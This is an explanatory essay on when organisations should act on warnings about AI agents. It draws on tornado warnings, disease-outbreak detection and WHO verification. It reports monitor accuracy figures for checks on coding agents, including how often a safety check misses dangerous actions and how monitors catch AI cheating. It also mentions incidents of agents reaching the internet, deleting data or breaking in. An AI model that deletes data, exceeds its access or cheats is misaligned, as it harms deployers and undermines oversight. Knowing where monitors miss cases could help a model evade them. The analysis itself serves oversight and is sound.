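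The same check did far worse in a stress test that used deliberately vague requests, such as clearing out old branches of code. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system stopped 27 of 142 dangerous actions (19 percent) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 percent), so in this test a block did not indicate whether an action was dangerous. Claude Code let some of the dangerous actions through without running the check, but the results were no more informative for the actions that did reach it. The gap between the two evaluations is a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure for a monitor.

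Developers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which compared 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour, found this trade-off in most of them. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating to reduce false alarms, and treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Serious incidents can be extremely rare. After its July review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, and a second scan of those by Claude found the same four incidents. That is more than two million flags for each incident. The first scan was deliberately broad, which was practical because a model sorted the results, but no deployer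 could cope with warnings that were so often false alarms.

Developers rarely publish enough to calculate precision, the share of alerts that prove correct. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It also caught every case that employees had reported separately, an encouraging sign that it misses few real problems. But without knowing the system's precision, another organisation can't tell how seriously to take an alert.

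### The rule for acting

A warning with a precision of 4.3 percent may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is right for the organisation that receives it. Let *C* be the net loss from acting on a false warning, such as a day's lost work. Let *L* be the net loss from not acting on a true warning, which is the harm that acting would have prevented minus the loss that acting would have caused.

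An organisation that acts makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of *C*. If it carries on, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, at a cost of *L*. Acting is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A warning with a 4.3 percent chance of being true justifies action if *L* is 50 times *C*, because the threshold is then 1/51, or about 2 percent. It does not if *L* is only 10 times *C*, which raises the threshold to 1/11, or about 9 percent. The break-even point is a loss about 22 times the cost of acting, because the detector raises about 22 false alarms for each true one. A manager can apply the same test without the formula by asking whether avoiding one real loss is worth 22 needless shutdowns.

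Suppose a hospital and a games studio run the same agent to manage files, and the developer sends both the 4.3 percent warning. The figures here are invented. The hospital uses the agent to file referral letters. Filing them by hand for a day would cost $10,000, while losing referrals would do about $1 million of harm. Its threshold is therefore about 1 percent, and it should switch the agent off. The studio uses the agent to sort artwork that it backs up every hour. A day without the agent would cost $5,000 and a deletion would cost $20,000, so *L* is $15,000 and the threshold is 25 percent. The studio should keep using the agent. If it switched the agent off for a day after each of 100 such warnings, it would spend $500,000 to avoid about $86,000 of losses.

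A developer that set one threshold for everybody would fail either the hospital or the studio. If it sent only warnings with at least a 5 percent chance of being right, the hospital would never hear of this one. If it sent every warning above 1 percent as an instruction to shut down, the studio would lose money by obeying. Roulston and Smith, cited in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), argue similarly that a weather forecaster who gives only a yes or no decides for the public how many false alarms to tolerate, while one who gives a probability leaves that choice to each person.

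The developer could not solve this by sorting its customers into careful hospitals and relaxed studios, because each customer's circumstances change and only the customer knows them. If the hospital's agent also picked out urgent referrals, a day without it might delay treatment and cost $100,000. The threshold would then be 10 percent, and the hospital should keep the agent running. The studio might have no backups in the week before a release.

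The threshold also depends on the action. If the studio can prevent the whole loss by spending $100 to remove the agent's permission to delete, its threshold for doing so is about 0.5 percent. Both organisations should then take that step at once, even though they disagree about shutting down. A deployer that hears about a fault in another firm's agent should estimate its own risk by multiplying the chance that the report is true by the chance that its own agent is exposed.

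A small firm may have little idea how much a deletion would cost it, but a rough guess is often enough, because the decision changes only when the estimate crosses the break-even point. The alternative is to rely on the sender's judgement, and senders have reasons to warn too often. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with staff at security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Some, who worked for outside firms that monitor customers' networks, described pressure to pass on anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or bring a fine. A needless alarm was a greater burden on the customer than on them.

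### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

The rule so far treats each warning separately. If false alarms make people less likely to respond next time, acting needlessly does more harm than the day's lost work. The best measurements come from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service records each one and whether a tornado followed. About three quarters of them are false alarms.

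Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in the false alarm ratio between parts of the United States to estimate the effect of false alarms on casualties. Their regression covered tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and controlled for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The effect held for several definitions of the local area and the period. These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the regression did not capture.

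Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) therefore asked people directly. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, they interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio over the previous three years were less likely to have protected themselves. After allowing for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

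People's impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict how they responded to warnings. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale of ten, although more than half of warnings were false in most of these areas. If false alarms do reduce responses, they apparently can do so even when people don't realise how common they are. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the link between false alarms and behaviour, and only 11 percent of the people they tried to reach took part.

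In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. However, the ratio averaged about 87 percent in respondents' counties, and around 30 percent of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. The surveys therefore mostly compared high ratios with very high ones, and could have missed an effect that appears at lower ratios.

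Taken together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms make people somewhat less likely to respond to warnings, but they don't show that people stop listening altogether. They also don't make a simple case for sending fewer warnings. According to Trainor and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the forecaster. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that the average notice before a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, while forecasters were trying to reduce false alarms.

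Security analysts are a closer comparison to technical staff who handle warnings as part of their job than households deciding whether to go down to the basement. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99 percent in the study's title is one analyst's estimate. According to interviews with 21 staff at seven centres, most of these alarms were what one of them called *benign triggers*, where the tool had correctly spotted something but there was a legitimate reason for it. For example, one tool kept flagging outdated versions of Java in companies that had many of them. A true warning about data deletion is similar if it goes to a deployer whose agent cannot delete anything. Better information about the recipient's systems could prevent such alarms, but a more accurate detector would not.

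Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how often analysts ignore real attacks, but they cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and staff in Bangalore alerted colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. In an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, however, analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem.

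The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code used to ask its user's permission before running many commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

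The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been more hurried than the others. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual approval with its own product. But the pattern fits the behaviour of Anthropic's customers, who approve 97 percent of requests to run a command. The same customers reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that people still pay attention to requests that are less frequent and give them more to judge.

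### Warnings of catastrophe

When the possible harm is catastrophic, the rule supports acting on almost any single warning. If *L* is a million times *C*, the threshold is about one in a million, and a 4.3 percent chance of disaster is far above it. The argument for acting on every warning is much weaker when such warnings are frequent and each false one makes people less likely to respond.

Suppose two detectors watch for the same rare catastrophe. One catches 99 percent of real cases but raises 200 false alarms before a real one, while the other catches 90 percent and raises ten. If each false alarm reduces the chance that people respond next time by 1 percent of its current value, that chance is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, after 200 false alarms. The more sensitive detector therefore protects people in about 13 percent of cases, and the stricter one in 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 81 percent.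 The size of the harm doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both results equally. Even if each false alarm reduced the response by only 0.05 percent, the two detectors would protect people about equally often.

The acting rule can take account of this. Let *d* be the chance that one needless response now leads people to miss a loss of the same size later. The cost of acting needlessly becomes *C* + *dL*, and the threshold becomes

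(*C* + *dL*) / (*C* + *dL* + *L*).

As *L* grows, the threshold now approaches *d* / (1 + *d*) instead of zero, so if *d* is 1 percent the threshold never drops below about 1 percent, however terrible the harm. Nobody has measured *d* for warnings about AI systems. Refusals in Anthropic's experiment fell by about 2 percent per request, but those requests came minutes apart, and warnings every few weeks would probably wear people down more slowly. If real catastrophes are very rare, *d* is smaller still, because there may be no later catastrophe to miss.

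False alarms can make people less willing to act on a warning even when lives are at stake. A resident of Carnation, where the evacuation siren had sounded falsely many times, told Nautilus that she would wait to find out whether the next alarm was real, even though "Waiting is probably not the right decision". Another resident drove to the evacuation site every time. In Ukraine, public alerts prevented as many as 45 percent of casualties in the first months of the war but became less effective over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). Weariness with the war may explain the decline just as well as false alarms would.

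Automatic responses avoid the problem of tired staff, but organisations are wary of them. Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the company's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most security teams avoid automated decisions that might disrupt the business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools.

Anthropic designed Claude Code so that each false alarm causes little disruption. With a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 200 harmless actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one needless block. If every block ended the session, few people would leave the check on. Instead, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system escalates to a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A deployer could prepare for warnings of catastrophic behaviour in the same way,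 by having a credible warning automatically remove the agent's most dangerous permissions and reserving a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

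## How disease surveillance sets alert thresholds

An organisation that sends warnings must first set an alert threshold, the level of evidence it needs before sending one. Public health agencies have long used statistics for this. A doctor who treats one case of food poisoning usually can't tell whether it belongs to an outbreak, so agencies count cases across many surgeries and hospitals. Software flags unusually high counts, and staff find out why.

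### Comparing today with last week

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places with little past data. It began as a temporary system for events such as the Olympic Games, but health departments increasingly used it all year round after September 2001 (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008, *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*). EARS has three rules, C1, C2 and C3.

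C1 uses the counts from the previous seven days as its baseline. It takes their mean and their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary), and expresses today's count as a number of standard deviations above the mean:

C1(*t*) = (count on day *t* − mean of days *t*−7 to *t*−1) / standard deviation of the same days

The software raises an alert if C1 is above 3. C2 is the same calculation with a baseline of days *t*−9 to *t*−3, which leaves out the two most recent days. C3 adds up three days of C2, counting only the part of each above 1, and raises an alert above 2:

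C3(*t*) = max(0, C2(*t*) − 1) + max(0, C2(*t*−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(*t*−2) − 1)

Suppose a hospital counts patients with severe diarrhoea for 12 days, and an outbreak begins on day 10:

9, 10, 9, 12, 7, 10, 13, 9, 10, **14, 15, 17**

On day 12 the C2 baseline is days 3 to 9. Those counts add up to 70, so the mean is 10. Their differences from the mean are −1, 2, −3, 0, 3, −1 and 0, and the squares of these add up to 24. Dividing by six (one less than the number of days) gives a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2. C2 is therefore (17 − 10) / 2 = 3.5. The baselines for days 10 and 11 contain the same numbers in a different order, so their mean and standard deviation are the same. Days 8 and 9 were ordinary and add nothing to C3.

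| Day | Count | C1 (alert above 3) | C2 (alert above 3) | C3 (alert above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 15 | 1.8 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| 12 | 17 | 2.0 | **3.5** | **5.0** |

C3 raises an alert on day 11 and C2 on day 12. C1 never does, because its baseline now includes days from the outbreak, which raise both the mean and the standard deviation. If the count stayed at 17 on day 13, C1 would fall to 1.5. Fricker and colleagues saw this effect in simulations, where C1 missed more of the large outbreaks when they lasted longer. The baseline can also stay too high after an outbreak ends. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to outbreak detection software, shows that after a German salmonella outbreak in 2011, the C1 limit was so high that a smaller outbreak would have gone unnoticed.

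Seven days of counts give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation, which makes false alarms more common. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) calculates that an ordinary day will exceed a threshold of three standard deviations 1.55 percent of the time, or about once in 65 days. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, the rate would be about 0.13 percent, or once in two years. Small counts raise the rate further. With a baseline of ones and twos, the paper puts the chance of a false alarm at 9.5 percent for each count tested.

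### Adding up small increases and allowing for the season

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far counts have exceeded expectations:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the difference between today's count and the expected count, in standard deviations. The allowance *k* is usually half the increase the agency wants to detect. Ordinary days bring the total back towards zero, while a run of slightly high days can push it past the threshold *h* and trigger an alert. In the hospital example, with an expected count of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and *k* set at 0.5, the total is 1.5 on day 10, 3.5 on day 11 and 6.5 on day 12. Fricker and colleagues used thresholds from 2.9 to 4.2. The lowest would trigger the alert on day 11 and the highest on day 12.

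Many diseases also have seasons, and a summer rise in food poisoning should not set off an alert every year. Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, developed a method for weekly reports in England and Wales that could cover many different infections without separate tuning for each. In its usual form it has four steps:

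1. Take the counts from the same week in each of the past five years and from the three weeks on either side, 35 weeks in all.
2. Fit a regression to them in which the logarithm of the expected count, μ, changes steadily over time (log μ = α + β*t*). The variance is φμ, where φ allows counts to vary more than pure chance would make them.
3. Give less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks, and fit the regression again.
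4. Predict this week's count, calculate an upper limit for it, and raise an alert if the actual count is higher.

*An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2012) found that the original algorithm raised too many false alarms. It used too few past weeks, and it discounted high past counts so readily that ordinary variation looked abnormal. The revised algorithm, published in full in 2013, uses all the weeks of past years, with a seasonal adjustment that divides the year into ten periods. It always includes the time trend, whereas the original did so only if the trend was statistically significant. It discounts a past week only if the week's standardised deviation from the regression is above about 2.6, where the original cut-off was 1. It also leaves out the latest 26 weeks, so that an outbreak already under way cannot raise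 its own threshold, and it takes the upper limit from the negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would explain.

The method also produces an *exceedance score*, which is the reported count minus the expected count, divided by the limit minus the expected count. If an agency expects 10 reports, has a limit of 20 and receives 25, the score is (25 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 1.5. A score of 1 or more is an alert, and staff can start with the highest scores.

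### False alarms against delay

A detector that runs every day will eventually raise a false alarm, so Fricker and colleagues measure the *average time between false alarms*, which is the average wait for an alert when there is no outbreak. The *delay before detection* is the time from the start of an outbreak to the first alert. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

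Suppose that daily counts are normally distributed and independent of one another, and that an outbreak raises the average by two standard deviations.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms | Average day of the outbreak on which the alert comes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 161 days | 3.2 |
| 3 | 741 days | 6.3 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 makes false alarms about 17 times rarer and the alert three times slower. A slow detector often misses short outbreaks entirely. It catches a three-day outbreak 88 percent of the time with a threshold of 2 and 40 percent of the time with a threshold of 3. Analysts plot the delay against the false alarm rate for every threshold. *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) calls this plot an activity monitoring operator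 characteristic curve.

Choosing a point on that curve takes judgment, because no formula can settle it. When China set up automatic alerts for hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection, senior epidemiologists and statisticians advised on the C3 threshold. After considering sensitivity, speed and precision together, they settled on 1.3 in May 2010, well below the American value of 2, according to *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*.

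The CDC tested its C1, C2 and C3 rules on 56,000 simulated sets of daily counts, most of them with outbreaks added. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) reports that C1 caught 60 percent of outbreaks, C2 71 percent and C3 82 percent, with similar delays. In the data without outbreaks, C1 and C2 each raised a false alarm on 2.8 percent of days (about once every 36 days), and C3 on 4.8 percent (about once every 21 days).

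To make a fairer comparison, Fricker and colleagues adjusted every method to give one false alarm per 100 days on average. In one scenario with medium-sized outbreaks, a CUSUM based on 56 days of data caught nearly 80 percent of the outbreaks that lasted 15 days. C1 and C2 caught between 25 and 35 percent, although they were up to a day or two faster when they caught one.

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 methods on 231,000 simulated weekly series, mostly at recommended or default settings. Some of their results were:

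| Method | Weeks with a false alarm | Average weeks between false alarms | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 100 | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 43 | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 14 | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 12 | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Basic CUSUM | 44.0% | 2 | 81% | 71% | 10% |

The intervals in the third column are calculated from the false alarm rates. The CUSUM that performed best in Fricker and colleagues' study raised a false alarm almost every other week here. They had first removed trends and weekday effects from the data and chosen the threshold to suit, so data preparation and the choice of threshold appear to matter at least as much as the formula.

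Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, found that a method designed for daily counts at Public Health England typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the revised Farrington method. However, it raised false alarms on 4.7 percent of days, compared with 1.9 percent for the Farrington method. An agency using it would therefore get a false alarm about every 21 days instead of every 53.

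Alerts are harder to evaluate on real data than in simulations, because researchers don't know exactly when each outbreak began. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues, 2025) applied C1 and C2 to records of visits to public clinics in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities between October 2022 and March 2024. The study compared the alerts with outbreaks in the official case reports, defined as at least 100 cases per 100,000 people over eight weeks. With settings chosen to keep false alarms low, the system caught 76.6 percent of outbreaks. It warned of 48.5 percent of outbreaks before the official figures reached that threshold, by up to four weeks. Even with these settings, only 36.5 percent of its warnings were associated with an outbreak. In 2,076 municipalities, the system raised at least one warning but the official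 figures never showed an outbreak. Some of those warnings may have been right, since Brazil's official system depends on doctors reporting cases and misses some of them.

### Watching 200 organisations at once

Suppose an exchange monitors 200 organisations, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any week. If the organisations are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm somewhere is

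1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The exchange would average two false alarms a week, although each organisation would see one only about every two years. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5 percent, the exchange would have to reduce each organisation's weekly chance to 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about 1 in 3,900.

The stricter limit makes real problems harder to detect. If counts are normally distributed, a 1 percent chance of a false alarm corresponds to a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and a 1 in 3,900 chance corresponds to 3.47. A real fault that raised one organisation's count by three standard deviations would trigger an alert in its first week 75 percent of the time under the looser threshold and 32 percent under the stricter one. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* describes corrections of this kind as potentially very conservative.

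England's disease surveillance system checked more than 3,300 organisms every week, using a limit that each should exceed by chance 0.5 percent of the time. If all of them had enough cases to test, there would be about 16 false alarms a week. Noufaily and colleagues considered this acceptable because staff ranked the alerts by exceedance score and could start with the most extreme. Another option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alerts that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* used this approach to detect the German salmonella outbreak of 2011.

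Rare diseases produce many of the false alarms because there are so many rare diseases. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested the English methods on real data and found that the diseases with the lowest counts had very low false alarm rates but produced more false alarms in total than any other group. The original method's false alarm rate was typically about twice that of the revised ones. In an exchange with hundreds of small members, most false alarms would probably also come from firms that seldom report anything.

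Monitoring many organisations also has an advantage, because an exchange can add their counts together. Suppose a fault raises the count at each of the 200 organisations by 0.3 standard deviations. Any one organisation, using the 1 percent threshold, would have about a 2 percent chance of an alert that week. In the combined count, chance variations partly cancel out and the increase becomes 0.3 × √200, or 4.2 standard deviations, which the same threshold would catch 97 percent of the time. Allévius and Höhle argue that local staff will nearly always notice a large cluster of disease cases, and that automatic detection is most useful for outbreaks scattered across regions. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extends the revised Farrington method to monitor sick leave across companies, which is close to what an exchange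 would need.

### How the World Health Organization checks reports

A statistical alert shows only that a count is high, so staff have to investigate before they warn anyone. In 1997, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a formal process for this, called outbreak verification. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how the process worked and gives results for its first two years.

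WHO received reports from governments, aid groups, email lists and a Canadian system that searched some 600 news sources and journals. A team at headquarters first assessed whether an event mattered internationally because it was serious or caused unexpectedly high rates of illness and death, could cross borders, might disrupt travel or trade, or would probably need outside help. If so, the team asked the regional office to confirm the details with the country's health authorities. The team could also ask organisations in the field, such as the Red Cross or Médecins Sans Frontières.

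Between July 1997 and July 1999, WHO sent 246 reports to about 800 health professionals in a weekly email. It later failed to substantiate two of them, or 0.8 percent. Unofficial sources such as the media had supplied 71 percent of the initial reports. Of the 69 other events that WHO followed up but left out of the email, 58 did not meet its criteria, four proved unfounded and seven remained unresolved.

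This is far higher precision than that of the Brazilian dengue system or any method tested by Bédubourg and Le Strat, though the figures measure different things. The team chose a small number of reports from a much larger flow and excluded the doubtful ones. WHO was also evaluating its own work, and Grein and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many important outbreaks the team never heard about.

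The team usually verified important events within 48 hours, and the median time from receiving a report to including the event in the weekly email was three days. The median time from the start of an outbreak to the first report was 18 days, among outbreaks whose start date WHO knew. Skipping verification would therefore have saved much less time than hearing about outbreaks sooner.

WHO also limited who could see unconfirmed reports. Its weekly email, sent only to subscribers, could include events that the team was still checking, while the public website carried only officially confirmed outbreaks. Critics argued that readers could judge unfiltered reports for themselves and that the public had to wait too long for information. WHO answered that most health workers lacked the time and contacts to sort through rumours. In a survey, 72 percent of recipients called the email very useful or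 indispensable.

Verification depends heavily on the country under suspicion. During the avian influenza outbreaks in Asia, affected governments had to show WHO that they had investigated each rumour properly, according to *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1*. Governments can have strong reasons not to report, including fear of trade restrictions. For this reason, the revised International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks, allow WHO to begin a response without official notification, according to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*. The same paper warns that inaccurate rumours can lead to social disruption and unwarranted sanctions, mainly in poorer countries that are less able to disprove them. WHO now has staff in 147 countries, territories and areas. It can also send a formal request to a national contact point that must be reachable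 at all times, a procedure described in *Global public health intelligence*.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

The Regulations, which countries adopted in 2005, also set a threshold for governments. Their second annex asks four questions about an event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

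If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. WHO's director-general then consults an expert committee and decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern".

Under the "any two" rule, an event can qualify for reporting before anyone knows how harmful it is. A likely overreaction by others counts under the fourth question as a reason to report. If countries are going to close their borders over a rumour anyway, WHO needs accurate information early.

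The system had its first major test in 2009, when WHO declared an emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus in April and a pandemic in June. WHO's pandemic scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how severe the illness was. H1N1 had spread widely, but many people took "pandemic" to mean a deadly disease, and some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect with the declaration. Most cases were mild, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

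Critics in the Council of Europe and the medical press accused WHO of exaggerating the threat, noting that some of its advisers had worked for drug companies and that it had kept the names of the emergency committee secret. In 2011, an independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it faulted WHO for the secrecy and for failing to give a consistent measure of severity. The declaration was not a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the 18,500 deaths that laboratories had confirmed. But WHO had given governments a measure only of how widely the virus had spread, and their decisions also depended on how severe it was.

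Amendments to the Regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, add a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already be an international emergency and must require faster and better coordinated international action. It must also have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. Wide spread alone was enough for the highest level in 2009, but it no longer is. Organisations that grade warnings about AI face similar choices, such as whether spread alone should justify the highest level.

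### Applying these methods to AI

WHO's four questions are easier to apply to AI than the statistics are. An exchange could ask whether an incident is serious or unexpected, whether it could recur at other organisations, and whether news of it is likely to make others shut down working systems. The Medicare breach looked minor on the first question, since the agent reached no personal information. It would still have qualified because it was unexpected and other organisations ran agents on similar research tasks.

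Statistical detection relies on counts, which are hard to interpret without data on how much the system was used. Suppose deployers report ten deletions by an agent in an ordinary week, with a standard deviation of about three. If use of the agent doubles and its error rate stays the same, they will report about 20, enough for an alert under the C2 rule. Health agencies have a related problem, because laboratories often report positive tests without saying how many tests they ran. During a German outbreak of *E. coli* in 2011, doctors tested more patients for stomach infections, and reports of campylobacter, a different infection, also rose. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* attributes that increase to the extra testing.

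AI companies have already produced an artificial cluster of this kind. Anthropic found all four of its incidents after OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 prompted it to search, but the earliest dated from January. A chart of incidents by date of report would show an outbreak that summer. An exchange should therefore record both when each incident happened and when somebody found it. Developers should also report how many runs they searched, as Anthropic did, because they have that number and deployers and exchanges usually do not.

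The baseline also changes with every new model. The Farrington method works best with five years of data, and its revised form ignores the latest 26 weeks, during which a developer may have replaced the model. The EARS rules need only a week or two, which is one reason the Brazilian researchers used them after the pandemic had disrupted their clinic records. But these rules cannot detect a fault present from the day of release, because the faulty behaviour would be part of the baseline. It would be better to compare deployers using the new version with similar deployers still using the old one in the same week. Developers that release a model in stages could do this easily.

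Voluntary reporting also makes the number of reports hard to interpret. A member of an exchange that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided not to disclose them. A rise in reports may only mean that a company has changed its policy, as OpenAI did when it adopted its disclosure framework in September. WHO's experience suggests that an exchange should also look for unofficial reports from customers, the press and outside researchers such as those who exposed the wiki episode.

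Weekly counts would also be too slow for some incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which was over in about three days. A faulty update to a hosted model can reach every deployer at once, so there may be no early phase when a few cases could serve as a warning. Software can count hourly, but this brings back the multiple-testing problem. A detector with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each check would raise one about every four days if it ran hourly. To limit false alarms to an average of one per 100 days, the chance at each check would have to be 1 in 2,400.

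Some incidents are too serious to wait for a count to reach a threshold. Health agencies respond to a single case of Ebola but only to larger clusters of campylobacter, and an exchange could divide its work the same way. Developers could count frequent, minor faults such as blocked deletions, and send a single confirmed break-in by an agent straight to people for verification. But those people would have less information than WHO does. Governments must give WHO an initial reply within 24 hours when it asks about an outbreak, and laboratories can usually identify the pathogen. No AI developer has a comparable duty to answer an exchange, and a test that fails to reproduce an agent's behaviour may prove very little.

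## How one false alarm becomes many

An organisation that cannot check a warning itself will often look at what others have done about it. If ten firms have already switched off the same agent, the warning seems well supported, even though all ten may have relied on one report that was wrong. In a *cascade*, one organisation after another acts on or repeats a warning because others did, without new evidence.

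One false alarm can become many even when firms don't copy each other's decisions. They may hear one report by several routes and mistake it for several reports, or they may all use the same detector and get the same wrong result. Copying, double counting and shared detector errors need different remedies.

An organisation can respond to another's incident without creating a cascade. For example, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's July 2026 review, which produced new evidence.

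### Copying earlier decisions

Two economic models explain how sensible people can end up copying a mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that people who can see earlier decisions may rationally copy them instead of using their own information, and that the outcome is inefficient. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) develops a similar idea in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

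Suppose several firms run the same agent, which is equally likely to be faulty or sound. They decide one after another whether to switch it off, and each will do so if a fault seems more likely than not. Each firm runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. It can see what earlier firms did but not what their tests showed. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin. Now suppose the agent is sound but the first two tests are wrong:

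1. Firm A's test wrongly indicates a fault. A has nothing else to go on, so it switches the agent off.
2. Firm B's test also wrongly indicates a fault. B can tell from A's decision what A's test showed, so it has two results that agree, and it switches off too.
3. Firm C's test correctly finds no fault. C knows what A found, but B may have found a fault or may have found none and tossed a coin. Allowing for both possibilities, C works out that a fault is still 57 percent likely. It switches off, against its own evidence.
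4. Firm D knows that C would have switched off whatever its test showed, so C's decision tells D nothing. D is in the same position as C and does the same, as does every firm after it.

C gets its 57 percent from Bayes' rule. If the agent is faulty, the chance that A and B both switch off is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. If it is sound, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. C's own test finds no fault in 30 percent of faulty agents and 70 percent of sound ones, so the probability of a fault is

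(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57.

When 100 firms have switched the agent off, the case against it still rests on two tests. The other 98 firms also ran tests, and about 69 of those would have given the right answer, but none of the 98 affected any firm's decision. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call this a "complete blockage of learning".

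If *p* is the accuracy of each test, the chance that the firms eventually settle on the wrong decision is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

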